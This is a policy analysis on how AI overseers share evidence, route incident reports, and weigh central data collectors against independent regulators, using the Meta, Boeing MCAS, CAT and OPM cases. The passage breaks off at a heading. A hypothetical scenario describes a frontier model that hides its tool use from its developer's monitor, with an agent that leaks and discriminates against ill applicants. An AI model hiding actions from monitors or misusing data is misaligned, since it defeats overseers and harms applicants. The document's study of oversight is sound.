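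Some AI risks are more like Archegos than money laundering, and an overseer might need only totals to monitor them. For example, a regulator can learn how many banks depend on one AI model by adding up contracts, without looking at customers' data. It should collect the figures separately from the banks and their suppliers, so that no company is the only source for its own total.

Banks also have a legal duty, mostly absent in AI, to report confirmed suspicions to a national financial intelligence unit, and BIS left that responsibility with them in Hertha's design. Nobody has a comparable duty to report that an ordinary loan agent steers people in financial distress towards expensive credit. Making someone responsible would help, but Credit Suisse's staff avoided demands that might have lost them a client, even though the bank had assigned analysts to Archegos, set limits on its risk and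 discussed it twice at a senior committee. An AI company that has to report its own customers will face the same temptation.

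## How regulators pass information to each other and decide who acts

Regulators hold different records under different laws, unlike the banks in Aurora and Hertha, which pooled one kind of record in one format. Regulators usually share records only when an official asks, an incident happens or a regular transfer is due. The trigger largely determines which kind of gap the transfer can close.

| Trigger | Who starts it | What moves | How quickly | Gap it can close |
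|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | The authority that wants the information | An answer to a particular question | Weeks or months | A visibility gap that the authority already suspects |
| Event | The company or authority that notices an incident | A report on that incident | Hours to weeks | A visibility gap about harm that somebody has noticed |
| Standing feed | Nobody, once the authorities have set it up | The same few facts about every case | Minutes to a year, depending on the schedule | A visibility gap, and a compositional blind spot if somebody matches the records |

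For the loan agent, the financial regulator might send a request asking the data protection authority whether the agent reads health-related email. The money-management company might report an event, such as a payment to a thief. With a standing feed, each regulator might send a monthly file of coded customer numbers with a yes or no for each, and an analyst would match the files. Only the feed would be likely to reveal the steering. Sharing information doesn't close a remit gap, though, and a regulator with good information may still leave the problem to someone else.

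### Why nobody asks

Officials usually ask another authority for information because something in their own records looks odd. In the example with 1,000 users, nothing in the financial regulator's records does, so its officials have no more reason to ask in the harmful world than in the harmless one. The data protection authority knows whose health email the agent read, but has no reason to think the financial regulator would want the list. A faster request form would not help, because neither authority has a reason to use it.

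Random requests could help, because even a small sample of matched records would usually reveal steering as extreme as in that example. But the law tends to require a specific reason for each request.

Sharing information after an incident has a similar weakness, because somebody must first recognise the incident. A lawful but expensive loan doesn't look like an incident to the customer, the lender or the company, so nobody reports it.

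A standing information feed can run before anyone suspects a problem, but someone still has to read it. Borgogno and Perrazzelli observe that authorities with limited capacity put their core tasks ahead of exploratory work on new technology. They also argue that AI-driven crises may develop so fast that authorities need to be able to start coordinating instantly, and they suggest automated links between the authorities' AI systems and those of private firms. These links are meant for stress tests and simulated crises, so they might do little about a harm that builds up slowly and never looks like a crisis.

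### When one authority needs another's law

In February 2019, Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, ordered Facebook, now Meta, to stop combining users' data from different sources without valid consent. Facebook had required anyone using its social network to let it combine their account data with data from Instagram, WhatsApp, and outside websites and apps that contained Facebook's tools, such as the Like button.

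Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, relied on the GDPR, which other authorities enforce, in its case against Facebook. According to *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), a commentary on the case, the authority found that Facebook had more than 95% of the daily users of private social networks in Germany, so people could not realistically refuse its terms and their consent was invalid under the GDPR. It also found that the unlawfully collected data gave Facebook an advantage over competitors that obeyed the law, which made the breach an abuse of Facebook's dominant position.

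The Bundeskartellamt had first consulted Germany's federal data protection commissioner, Hamburg's commissioner and Ireland's Data Protection Commission in October and November 2018. They confirmed that they were not investigating similar facts and did not object.

Meta challenged the decision, and a German court asked the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) whether a competition authority could make findings about the GDPR. In July 2023 the CJEU held that an authority could if it needed the finding to establish the abuse (CJEU, 2023). The court reasoned that personal data had become so important to online competition that ignoring data protection law would weaken competition law. It also noted that the GDPR has rules for how data protection authorities cooperate with each other, but that no EU law set specific rules for their cooperation with competition authorities. The court therefore built a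 procedure from a general duty in the EU treaties, under which public authorities must help each other in good faith.

1. The competition authority checks whether a data protection authority or the court has already ruled on the same or similar conduct. If so, it cannot contradict that ruling, but it can draw its own conclusions about competition.
2. It must consult the data protection authorities if it is unsure what a ruling covers, if they are investigating similar conduct, or if nobody is investigating and it suspects a breach.
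3. The data protection authority must answer within a reasonable time.
4. If it does not answer or has no objection, the competition authority may continue.

The last step prevents a busy or reluctant authority from blocking a case by staying silent. But the court did not define a reasonable time, and the duty to consult begins only when the competition authority has noticed a data protection problem. The procedure improves the rules for replying to requests, but it does not require a data protection authority to volunteer what it knows.

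*Meta v Bundeskartellamt* suggests the same reasoning could apply to the European Commission's competition cases. The reasoning probably also applies to a national AI authority that has to interpret the GDPR, since the duty to cooperate covers all national authorities applying EU law. German law goes further and expressly lets competition, data protection and consumer authorities exchange personal data and trade secrets they need for their work, and use them in their cases.

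### What the law lets authorities share

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else who applies the Act to keep what they learn confidential. This protects trade secrets and source code, investigations, and public and national security. Authorities keep their rights and duties to exchange information with each other and issue warnings. The Commission and member states can also exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU with which they have confidentiality agreements.

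Article 78 has two other rules that make it harder for authorities to combine what they know. Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary to assess an AI system's risk and to use their powers under the Act. They must also delete the data once they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for. Both rules are sensible for offices that may hold a company's source code, but data for a random check is hard to describe as strictly necessary, and an authority may have deleted a record by the time another discovers why it matters.

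In the UK, each regulator has its own disclosure rules. The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 prohibits the FCA from passing on confidential information without the consent of the people who supplied it and those it concerns, unless regulations allow disclosure to a particular recipient for a particular function (a "gateway"). Under the Enterprise Act 2002, the CMA can disclose information to help another body perform certain functions, but must first consider the public interest and the possible harm to businesses and individuals. The Data Protection Act 2018 restricts what the ICO can disclose, but removes most legal barriers to giving the ICO information that it needs.

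These gateways mostly permit sharing rather than require it, and wrongful disclosure is a criminal offence under all three laws. Officials therefore risk prosecution if they share too much, but are unlikely to be penalised for sharing too little. They generally also need to know which of the recipient's functions the information would help before they can use a gateway. An FCA official with a list of costly loans would need to guess that the ICO might be interested in them, which is the original problem again. Agreements between regulators can make sharing routine, and the DRCF gives its four members somewhere to discuss what they need, but neither can override these laws.

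An authority may legally receive information from another authority but be unable to use it as evidence. In a 1992 case about Spanish banks, the EU's Court of Justice held that national authorities could not use as evidence what the banks had told the Commission for its competition work. But the authorities did not have to suffer "acute amnesia" and could treat the information as a reason to open their own investigation. The restriction protects companies from having answers they were compelled to give for one purpose used for another. The same concern applies to the EU's limits on moving evidence between its platform and AI cases, described earlier.

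One regulator may help another more by suggesting what to investigate than by handing over its files. For example, a data protection authority might suggest that the financial regulator compare customers whose emails mention an illness with customers whose emails do not. The financial regulator could then use its own powers to get the evidence. This takes longer, but it avoids a dispute about where the evidence came from.

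### Who receives reports of AI incidents

Incident reporting starts with a legal duty instead of a request. The table compares EU rules with the laws of California and New York.

| Rule | Who reports, and what triggers it | Deadline | Recipient | Where the report can go next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers, after a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | The market surveillance authority where the incident happened | The Commission immediately, and fundamental-rights bodies if the incident concerns their laws |
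| EU code of practice, models with systemic risk | Model makers, for similar harms and for serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Other authorities, subject to Article 78 |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers, for catastrophic harm, for injuries caused by stolen models or loss of control, or for a model that deceives its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk | 15 days; 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger | The state's emergency office, or a suitable public-safety authority if the danger is imminent | The governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, at the office's discretion |
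| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers, for similar incidents | 72 hours | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | Broadly as in California |

The code of practice is voluntary, but the Act still requires a company that does not sign it to report serious incidents involving its most capable models. California exempts incident reports from its public-records law, and the public will get only an anonymised annual summary.

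All these deadlines depend on when a company learns about the incident. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* warns that this rewards weak monitoring, because a firm that barely monitors its AI can plausibly claim ignorance, while a careful firm collects evidence against itself. It also points out that agents vary their behaviour, so a single breach reveals little about whether the same AI will repeat it. Reports are therefore most useful when somebody can compare many of them.

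### Following one incident through the rules

Suppose in March 2028 a Californian company updates its frontier model, and the new version sometimes hides its use of tools from the company's monitor. A bank in Dublin has built a credit-assessment agent on the model and runs it under the bank's own name, so the bank is the provider of a high-risk system. After the update, the agent starts rejecting applicants whose emails mention an illness, and sends some of those emails to an outside comparison service.

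If everyone recognises their part of the problem, the authorities receive five reports.

- The bank tells Ireland's Data Protection Commission about the leaked emails within 72 hours, because the GDPR has its own reporting duty for data breaches.
- The bank reports the rejections to Ireland's financial supervisor within 15 days as a breach of fundamental-rights law. The supervisor informs the fundamental-rights bodies and the European Commission.
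- The model maker tells the AI Office within 15 days, provided it has learned that its model contributed to the rejections.
- The model maker tells New York within 72 hours that the model deceived its monitor.
- It tells California's emergency office the same thing within 15 days.

No authority automatically receives all five. The Commission comes closest, since it gets the model maker's report through its AI Office and hears about the rejections from the Irish supervisor, but it does not automatically receive the data-breach report. California's law allows its emergency office to forward reports to state and federal bodies but does not mention foreign regulators.

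The Commission would also have to notice that its two reports concern the same event. The bank would probably name its own product, and the model maker would name a version of its model. A simple remedy would be to require every report to state the model and version so that the Commission could match them, but this works only if the supplier tells the bank which version it is using.

In practice, there might be only one report. The bank could think the new version was simply lending more cautiously. The model maker could decide that hiding a loan search does not materially increase the risk of a catastrophe, so neither US state would be entitled to a report. The Data Protection Commission would know about the leaked emails but not that they had led to people being denied loans.

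### Fragments inside a single agency

A single regulator may still fail to combine information about the different parts of a system. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight-control function called MCAS pushed the nose down. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had approved the aircraft, then set up the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), whose members came from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities.

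JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) found that the description of MCAS was scattered across several documents, many of them revisions of papers for an older 737. Boeing had designed MCAS for high speeds and extended it to low speeds during flight tests, but did not update the safety assessment to cover the change. Some FAA staff may have heard about MCAS in briefings, but the documents the agency received would not have shown its engineers how MCAS was built or how far it could move the controls.

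A separate FAA board decided what training pilots needed. By then, the draft pilots' manual no longer described MCAS. JATR concluded that the board could not have known the full effect of the change and would not have realized that its information was insufficient.

This was mainly a visibility gap within one agency, but there was also an action gap, because nobody had a clear duty to answer a question about the whole aircraft. FAA staff had raised a concern that many small differences from the older 737 could together require more pilot training. Boeing replied that there was no precedent for assessing the cumulative effect and that FAA guidance did not require it. The FAA accepted this answer in January 2016.

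The FAA first kept the safety documents for MCAS, the flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX, for its own review. It later delegated that review to a Boeing unit that did certification work on the FAA's behalf. Limited staffing may have contributed to this decision. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, while the Boeing unit had about 1,500. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), an international panel that examined the certification, believed that FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

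Its members recommended that the FAA reject descriptions of a function that are spread over several documents. An AI regulator could similarly require a single description of everything an agent does, from reading an email to making a payment. The company behind the loan agent could write most of it, but would need the comparison service's help to explain the ranking.

### Why overseers wait for each other

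An overseer may also do nothing because it expects another to do the work. *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making* (Gailmard, 2009) models several legislators who can each spend resources to investigate how a government agency carries out a project. The findings leak, so one legislator's investigation informs them all. Depending on the resources an investigation requires, the legislators may investigate less than would be in their joint interest.

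The volunteer's dilemma, a simpler model from game theory, shows how large the effect can be. Suppose an investigation of the loan agent is worth b = 10 to every regulator and costs the regulator that carries it out c = 6. A single regulator would always investigate, but with n regulators, each would prefer that another did it.

If all of them behave alike, they settle on a probability q of waiting at which investigating and waiting are equally attractive. Investigating gives a regulator b − c for certain. Waiting gives it b unless all the others wait too, which happens with probability qⁿ⁻¹. The two are equal when qⁿ⁻¹ = c/b, so the chance that nobody investigates is

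qⁿ = (c/b)ⁿᐟ⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾.

The chance that nobody acts rises with the number of regulators, from 36% with two to 51% with four. The basic argument for naming a lead regulator is that the game has another stable outcome, in which one particular regulator always investigates and the others rely on it.

A regulator that expects to receive another's findings has less reason to produce its own. Better tools might not solve this problem. In *Multiple Principals and Outside Information in Bureaucratic Policy Making*, Gailmard (2002) found that it gets worse as overseers care more about oversight and as investigations become more effective. The model concerns legislators, though, and regulators have legal duties and may want the credit for acting first.

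Credit seems to matter. *Politicians, Bureaucrats, and Development* compares nearly half a million Indian villages and finds that a rural employment programme ran about 10% better where officials answered to one politician instead of several. The difference was smaller where politicians could claim credit for improvements. A village jobs programme differs greatly from AI regulation, but the result suggests that regulators should publicly credit every authority that contributes to a case.

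### Ways to make agencies coordinate

Freeman and Rossi (2012), in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, compare the tools that US agencies use when their responsibilities overlap.

| Tool | What it requires | US example |
|---|---|---|
| Optional consultation | Nothing; an agency may ask for advice | Informal contact between agencies |
| Mandatory consultation | The agency must ask before it acts | Consulting wildlife agencies about threatened species |
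| Public response | It must publish the advice and its reply | Pesticide rules |
| Default position | It must follow the advice unless this would conflict with its legal duties, and publish its reasons | Hydropower licences |
| Concurrence | It needs the other agency's approval | Rules on coal-mining waste |
| Agreement | Agencies promise to share work or information, usually without a court being able to enforce it | Sharing data on energy trading |
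| Joint rules | Agencies write binding rules together | Vehicle efficiency and emissions |

Stronger consultation tools make advice harder to ignore, but requiring the second agency's approval also gives it a veto. Freeman and Rossi warn that agencies with shared responsibility may shirk and blame each other for failures. They argue that firm commitments reduce this by giving agencies a way to hold each other to account. They expect agreements to work best where agencies see a need to coordinate, have the resources and do not disagree much. Consultation tools are also limited in addressing action gaps, because they apply only after an agency has decided to act and cannot make it open a case.

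Naming a lead regulator makes one agency responsible for coordination, but that may not be enough. In 2005 Congress told the US Department of Energy to coordinate permits for power lines on federal land. The next year, nine agencies signed an agreement that made the department the lead, but applicants still had to go from one agency to the next. A new agreement in 2009 gave the lead to the departments that managed most of the land, and to the energy regulator for other projects. It also set timetables and required one shared record of each case. The new leads were more closely connected to the permit decisions than the Department of Energy apparently had been.

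Even a strong lead regulator will tend to focus on the law it enforces. If the FCA led on the loan agent, it might examine prices and sales carefully but leave the health email to the ICO. The other regulators might also look less closely once another was in charge. An agreement could reduce both risks by requiring the lead to record what each of the others had checked.

A duty to reply makes it harder for an authority to ignore a warning. The AI Office, for example, has four months to tell a national authority whether it will act, and the procedure in the Meta case also included a duty to reply. But an overstretched authority can reply on time that it has other priorities and never investigate. Publishing the authority's reasons would discourage weak excuses, but it might warn the company or reveal confidential information.

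Joint investigations bring together the evidence and the power to act. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* describes coordinated action by the French, British, Italian and Greek data protection authorities against Clearview AI, which had collected more than three billion images of faces. The four authorities still issued separate decisions between December 2021 and July 2022, although they were applying very similar laws. A joint case about the loan agent would be harder, because the FCA, the ICO and the CMA would have to combine evidence under three sets of disclosure rules and agree on what counted as a breach. One regulator might also dominate, as Freeman and Rossi warn can happen in shared decisions.

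The three regulators could start by jointly running the test with planted health emails. Because the customers in the test would be fictional, the regulators could share the results without exchanging any real person's data.

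## What can fail when one body collects everything

A permanent central collector could run such tests alone and match records without negotiating with three regulators. For the loan agent, it might receive the email service's access logs, the comparison service's rankings, the lenders' prices and the bank's payments every night, and it could find the steering within days. But all the overseers would then share the collector's weak points. Keeping a second copy, as engineers often do to protect important systems, would help with only some of these failures.

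| Failure | In the loan example | Would a second copy of the database help? |
|---|---|---|
| Breach | A thief gets customers' emails, debts and account details together | No, because the thief has two places to try |
| Outage | No regulator can check the agent until the database returns | Yes, unless both copies depend on the same supplier or budget |
| Wrong or manipulated data | The comparison service sends false rankings, and every regulator relies on them | No, because the copy contains the same errors |
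| Capture by industry or government | A company or a minister persuades the collector to ignore some cases or to pursue particular people | Only if somebody else controls the copy and can act on it |
| Inherited blind spot | The collector's software never compares health email with prices, so nobody does | No, because only a different method would find the pattern |
| Other overseers relax | The financial regulator inspects fewer lenders because the centre is watching | No, and it might encourage them to relax further |

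### How a shared cause changes the arithmetic

Suppose three overseers each miss 10% of the harmful cases that they are able to detect. If their misses are independent, the chance that all three miss the same case is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. Now suppose all three get their records from one central feed, which loses 2% of cases without anyone noticing. The chance that all three miss a case becomes

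0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001 = 0.021,

or about 2.1%, which is 21 times as high.

Adding a fourth overseer who uses the same feed would lower the figure only to 2.01%. Halving the feed's losses would lower it to 1.1%. Giving one of the three overseers a separate source of records would lower it to 0.3%, because that overseer could still receive cases lost from the feed.

The overseers also need a rule for when to act. Suppose each overseer raises a false alarm on 5% of harmless cases. The table compares three rules, first with independent errors and then with a faulty feed. The last column assumes that errors in the feed make all three overseers raise a false alarm on 1% of harmless cases.

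| Rule | Misses, independent | Misses, feed loses 2% | False alarms, independent | False alarms, feed misleads on 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act on any alarm | 0.1% | 2.1% | 14.3% | 15.1% |
| Act if two of three agree | 2.8% | 4.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Act only if all three agree | 27.1% | 28.6% | 0.01% | 1.0% |

A shared fault most increases the kind of error a rule is meant to prevent. Acting on any alarm is meant to prevent misses, but the lossy feed multiplies that rule's misses by 21. When all three overseers have read the same wrong record, their agreement is weak evidence that an alarm is real, so requiring it does little to prevent false alarms.

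Sah and Stiglitz's *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986) compares such rules in organisations that approve or reject investment projects. In what they call a polyarchy, either of two units can approve a project. In a hierarchy, the second unit sees only what the first has approved, and both must agree. If each unit independently approves a project with probability p, the polyarchy approves it with probability 1 − (1 − p)² and the hierarchy with probability p². The polyarchy therefore accepts more good projects and more bad ones. Which design is better depends on how common good projects are and how much each kind of mistake costs.

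The same reasoning applies to alarms. If 100 of 100,000 loan cases are harmful, acting on any single alarm would find nearly all 100 and wrongly flag about 14,250 others. Requiring two alarms would find about 97 and wrongly flag about 720. Acting on a single alarm is worth it only if missing one harmful case is worse than investigating about 5,000 harmless ones. That probably isn't true for an overpriced loan, but it could be for an agent that might be breaking into a hospital's systems.

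Overseers can share a cause of failure even when the feed works perfectly. Reliability engineers use the term beta factor for the share of a component's failures that come from a cause common to all the components. Suppose three overseers each miss 10% of cases. If their misses were independent, all three would miss the same case 0.1% of the time. If one in ten of each overseer's misses came from a blind spot in a method they all use, that figure would rise to about 1.1%. Testing the overseers one at a time would not reveal the problem, because each would still miss 10%. A central body that supplied every regulator with the same AI monitor could easily create this kind of weakness, since different language models already tend to make the same mistakes.

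### The Consolidated Audit Trail

US securities regulators have built a very large central collector. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, share prices plunged and mostly recovered within minutes. Trading was spread over about 50 competing venues, and The Fiscal Times reported that the SEC was shocked at how hard it was to understand what had happened. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* describes months of sifting through trade data before regulators blamed one trader's automated sale of 75,000 futures contracts.

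Regulators already had several audit trails. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) explains that combining them was slow and prone to error, partly because some shared no fields that could link their records. In 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges to build a single system, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), which follows each order for shares or options from when a broker receives it until it is executed or canceled. The exchanges reported that it was fully running in July 2024, 14 years after the crash. It took in 154 trillion events that year, more than ten times the number projected in the original plan.

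The system can find things that no single broker can. Anyone who trades at least $20 million of shares in a day must register with the SEC as a large trader. Someone who trades $12 million through each of two brokers in a day exceeds that threshold, but neither broker knows it. An industry group told the SEC that the system could identify such people by adding up all the trades under one coded customer number.

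Even so, the CAT would not contain the futures sale that regulators blamed for the flash crash. It covers only markets the SEC oversees, and futures fall under another regulator. A central AI collector would likewise miss whatever its founding law did not cover. Regulators used to searching one very large database might also forget what it leaves out.

A central record can also put events in the wrong order. Under a proposal described in Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026), firms would have to keep most clocks within 50 milliseconds of official time. Two compliant firms' clocks could still differ by 100 milliseconds, long enough for automated traders to place and cancel an order. The record could then show a reaction before its cause. AI agents that trade or negotiate with each other would create the same problem.

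#### Cost and lawsuits

The SEC estimated in 2016 that the consolidated audit trail (CAT) would cost about $55.8 million a year to run, but the exchanges' first budget for 2025 was more than $248 million. Jones Day (2025) puts the development cost at over $1 billion, though the law firm represented Citadel Securities, a trading firm that was fighting the system's funding in court. The budget for 2026 fell to about $156 million. Some of the savings affect what regulators can see. In March 2026 the SEC approved changes that include keeping data for less time, according to XBRL International's *SEC pushes ahead with cost reductions to consolidated audit trail* (2026).

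Citadel Securities and the American Securities Association, a trade group, had challenged a 2023 order that let the exchanges pass all their costs on to brokers. ThinkAdvisor's *Citadel Securities Wins Case on SEC Audit Trail Funding* (2025) reports that in July 2025 a federal appeals court found the order "arbitrary and capricious" but put its decision on hold so that the SEC could reconsider. The database kept running, and the SEC then approved a two-year funding model, which FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model* describes as an equal split among the exchange, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker.

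The same two challengers have gone back to court over the new model. *Brief of Senator Tom Cotton and 11 Other Members of Congress* (2026) supports them. A separate class action disputes the SEC's authority to require the system at all.

These cases matter beyond their cost because a court ruling or a lack of funding can shut down a database. The SEC says the CAT is now the only source that shows regulators orders across markets. FINRA, the industry's own regulator, retired an older audit trail in 2021. The remaining request system covers only completed trades, so it omits the cancelled orders investigators need to catch people who place fake orders to move a price. Retiring the older system saved firms from reporting twice but removed a partial fallback.

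#### Security and control

The original plan for the CAT required social security numbers, dates of birth and account numbers. The SEC dropped that requirement in 2020, and in 2025 it stopped requiring the names and addresses of US individuals. In January 2026 it allowed the exchanges to delete the remaining customer details. A coded number still links one customer's trades across brokers, but a regulator who needs the customer's name has to ask the brokers for it.

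This made the central database less attractive to thieves, but it left regulators relying on the older request system. An industry group warned the SEC that a single response through that system could contain tens or hundreds of thousands of Social Security numbers in plain text. Removing data from a central database is therefore an improvement only if the system regulators use instead is secure.

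In July, as Randall reported in *Sensitive-data lapse at SEC intensifies calls to strip CAT* (2026), the American Securities Association cited an investigation into leaked SEC case files as evidence that personal data in the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) was a continuing risk. The leaked files reveal little about how well the CAT is protected, but they weaken the argument that data is safe because a government agency holds it.

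On 20 November 2026, the SEC proposed taking over the CAT from the 29 exchanges and associations that run it and paying for it with money from Congress. The public can comment until 25 January 2027. Several large exchanges and Citadel support public funding. In *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, SIFMA, which represents the securities industry, blames flaws in the current governance for insular decisions and large cost overruns.

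Direct control would give the system one accountable owner, but it would replace the risk that the exchanges run the database in their own interest with the risk that a government uses it against its opponents. The SEC itself asked in April what controls would stop a "bad actor" among the regulators from monitoring someone out of "personal, competitive, or political animus". *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* (Randall, 2026) quotes the head of the American Securities Association, who welcomed the November proposal and called the existing system "a honeypot of sensitive investor information". A change of owner alone would not reduce the amount of information the system holds.

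### The theft of 21.5 million background checks

The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) handles staffing for the federal government, and in 2015 it also ran most of the government's background checks. That year, it disclosed that hackers had stolen records of 21.5 million people from those checks. Computer Weekly's *Basic security could have prevented OPM breach says report* divides them into 19.7 million applicants and 1.8 million others. The others were mostly applicants' spouses or partners, according to a letter from Senator Mark Warner (2025), who also notes that investigators attributed the theft to China. SecurityWeek adds that the hackers took the fingerprints of 5.6 million people, which can't be changed like passwords.

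A separate theft of 4.2 million personnel files affected many of the same people. With both sets, a foreign intelligence service could match someone's job with their family and background. This was possible because the government had stored so much material about its staff in one agency.

Nextgov's *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012* (2016) reports that an investigation by the Republican majority on the House oversight committee found traces of hackers in OPM's network from 2012. The committee concluded that basic security measures could have prevented the breach, and that nobody will ever know for certain which documents the hackers took because OPM had logged too little of its network activity. Centralisation greatly increased how much one negligent agency could lose, though it did not cause the negligence.

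The government has paid for identity protection for more than ten years. OPM (2015) announced an initial three-year contract for $133 million. Congress extended the protection to ten years, until September 2026. As that deadline approached, CyberScoop reported that lawmakers had introduced a bill to cover about 4.2 million federal employees for life.

OPM was also a poor source of evidence about its own failure. According to the House Oversight Committee's *The OPM Data Breach* (2016), OPM did not fully answer any of the committee's requests on time before it received a subpoena in February 2016. During the investigation, it returned a security company's device with all the data deleted. The committee got much of its information from contractors. A body that collects everything about an AI system should therefore send its access logs to an outside body as they are written, since it may later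 have reasons to hide or lose them.

Splitting records among several bodies doesn't always make them safer. Suppose ten regulators each hold a tenth of the records and each has a 2% chance of a breach in a year. The chance of at least one breach is 18%, compared with 2% for a single database with equally good security. The average loss is the same in both cases, 2% of all records a year. If a specialist team cut the central database's risk to 1%, its average loss would fall to 1% of all records a year.

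Opponents of a central database therefore need a further argument. One is that it would attract more skilled attackers. Another is that a thief can do more harm with matched records, as in the OPM case. A third is that a single breach could expose everything at once, whereas ten separate regulators would be extremely unlikely to all be breached in the same year if they did not share a supplier.

### The dispute over redundancy

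The alternative to one collector is several agencies with overlapping work. In *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969), Martin Landau defended such overlap against reformers, who have often treated it as waste. He borrowed from engineers who build reliable machines from unreliable parts by including more than one part that can do the same job. If the agencies fail independently, three that each fail 10% of the time will all fail together only 0.1% of the time, compared with 1% for a single very good agency.

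Landau's argument holds only if the parts fail independently. If the UK created a central AI regulator like the one in Lord Holmes's bill, the financial and data protection regulators should therefore keep their own inspectors, complaints and sources of data. If they gave these up and worked from the new authority's files, the country would still pay for several agencies, but together they would not be much more reliable than one. The same applies to an incident database. Companies could file each report once, and two bodies could store and check it separately, which would preserve some independence without doubling the paperwork.

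Agencies also differ from machine parts because they can choose how hard to work. Michael Ting's *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (2003) models a politician who decides how many agencies should do the same task. As in the volunteer's dilemma, each agency may leave the work to the others. Overlap can still help when the agencies' goals differ from the politician's, but it helps less when at least one agency's goals are already close to the politician's.

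Before lawmakers add an AI regulator, they can use Ting's result to ask whether an existing regulator is already willing and able to do the job. If the FCA already wants to find steering in loans and has the means to do it, a second agency with the same job could mainly give the FCA a reason to do less. A second agency with different priorities is more valuable if the FCA is under pressure to help financial firms grow. Similarly, an incident database might lead a regulator to wait for reports instead of searching for incidents itself.

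In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Scott Sagan describes three ways in which adding guards may not make nuclear sites safer. An added guard could be an insider who helps the thieves, guards may leave the work to each other, and managers who feel better protected may take more risks. Safety equipment can backfire too. In 1966, a reactor near Detroit partly melted after a piece of metal that engineers had added for safety came loose and blocked the coolant.

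The risk of an insider leak grows with every organisation that can open a central database. If each has a 1% chance a year of employing someone who leaks the records, 30 organisations with full access have a 26% chance a year of at least one leak. Backup copies protect against outages but also give thieves more places to steal from. Splitting control of the decryption keys can ease this trade-off.

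Relaxation can cancel out the benefit of a central monitor entirely. Return to the three independent overseers who together miss 0.1% of cases, and add a central monitor that misses only 5%. If nobody changes their behaviour, the combined miss rate falls to 0.005%. But suppose each of the original three relaxes and begins to miss 40%. The combined rate is then

0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.0032,

or 0.32%, three times as high as before the centre existed. In this example the centre makes things worse once the others' individual miss rates rise above about 27%. Companies could relax as well, for example by releasing an agent with less testing because they expect the incident database to reveal any problem early.

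Landau explains what overlap can achieve if failures are independent, and Ting and Sagan explain why people in organisations may not keep them independent, so the three works disagree less than they first appear to. None of them measures how much AI regulators relax when another body is also checking. A new authority could estimate this by giving the other regulators a few unannounced test cases each year and comparing how many they found before and after it opened.

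### When a central collector is worth the risk

The best argument for a central collector is that it can find harms that appear only when records are combined, which the reliability calculation above left out. Suppose these harms make up 10% of all harmful cases. Three independent overseers who never compare records would miss all of them and 0.1% of the rest, or about 10.1% of all harmful cases. Replacing the three with a central collector that misses 5% of all harmful cases would roughly halve the number missed, even though the collector is a single point of failure.

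If only 1% of harmful cases need a joined view to be detected, the separate overseers do better than the centre, missing about 1.1% of harmful cases rather than 5%. With these numbers, the two designs perform equally when about 5% of harmful cases need a joined view. Nobody has measured that share for AI systems, so it is too early to claim confidently that either design is better.

Adding a central body while keeping the existing overseers looks better in both cases. The combined miss rate would be about 0.5% if 10% of harm can be detected only with the joined view, and 0.05% if 1% can, provided that the other overseers keep their own sources and stay as vigilant. This is demanding, and governments may find it hard to fund two sets of overseers when one appears to be enough.

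A central body has other advantages that the arithmetic doesn't capture. It can make companies use the same model names and record formats, which regulators lacked when they tried to reconstruct the flash crash. It can afford specialists that ten small agencies could not each hire, although the EU's AI Office shows that a central body may also struggle for resources. It is also clear who is responsible when a central body fails, whereas in the Archegos case several overseers had part of the evidence and none had the job of combining it.

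## Joining evidence without handing over the raw data

Regulators can sometimes answer a question without pooling the records behind it, so they don't always need a central collector. In the example with 1,000 users, they would only need to know how many users are on both the data protection authority's list of 500 whose health email the agent read and the financial regulator's list of 500 who saw the costly loan. That number is 250 in the harmless case and 500 in the harmful one.

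Several methods can produce that number, or something close to it, while exposing less than a full exchange of files would. The ICO's *Privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs)* (2023), a guide for organisations that use large sets of personal data, covers most of them. The table lists the methods roughly from most to least revealing, although how much an enclave releases depends on its program.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Whom the overseers must trust | How it can fail |
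|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching by linking identifier | Both lists, with a shared label for each user | A joined record for each user | Whoever matches the lists | Somebody works out who is behind the labels |
| Yes-or-no query | One name or event | Yes or no | The body that answers | A false answer, or enough questions to rebuild the list |
| Private set intersection | Both lists, masked | The users on both lists, or only their number | Each other, to use their real lists | Made-up entries |
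| Secure multi-party computation | Records split into random-looking shares | Any result agreed in advance | The computers' operators, not to combine their shares | Operators collude, or one switches off its computer |
| Statistics with added noise | Exact figures | Approximate figures | Whoever adds the noise | Too many questions, or an effect too small to see through the noise |
| Secure enclave | Full records, readable only inside a protected part of a processor | Whatever the approved program releases | The chip maker and the program's authors | A flaw in the chip or program, or a physical attack |

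### Labels that let records match

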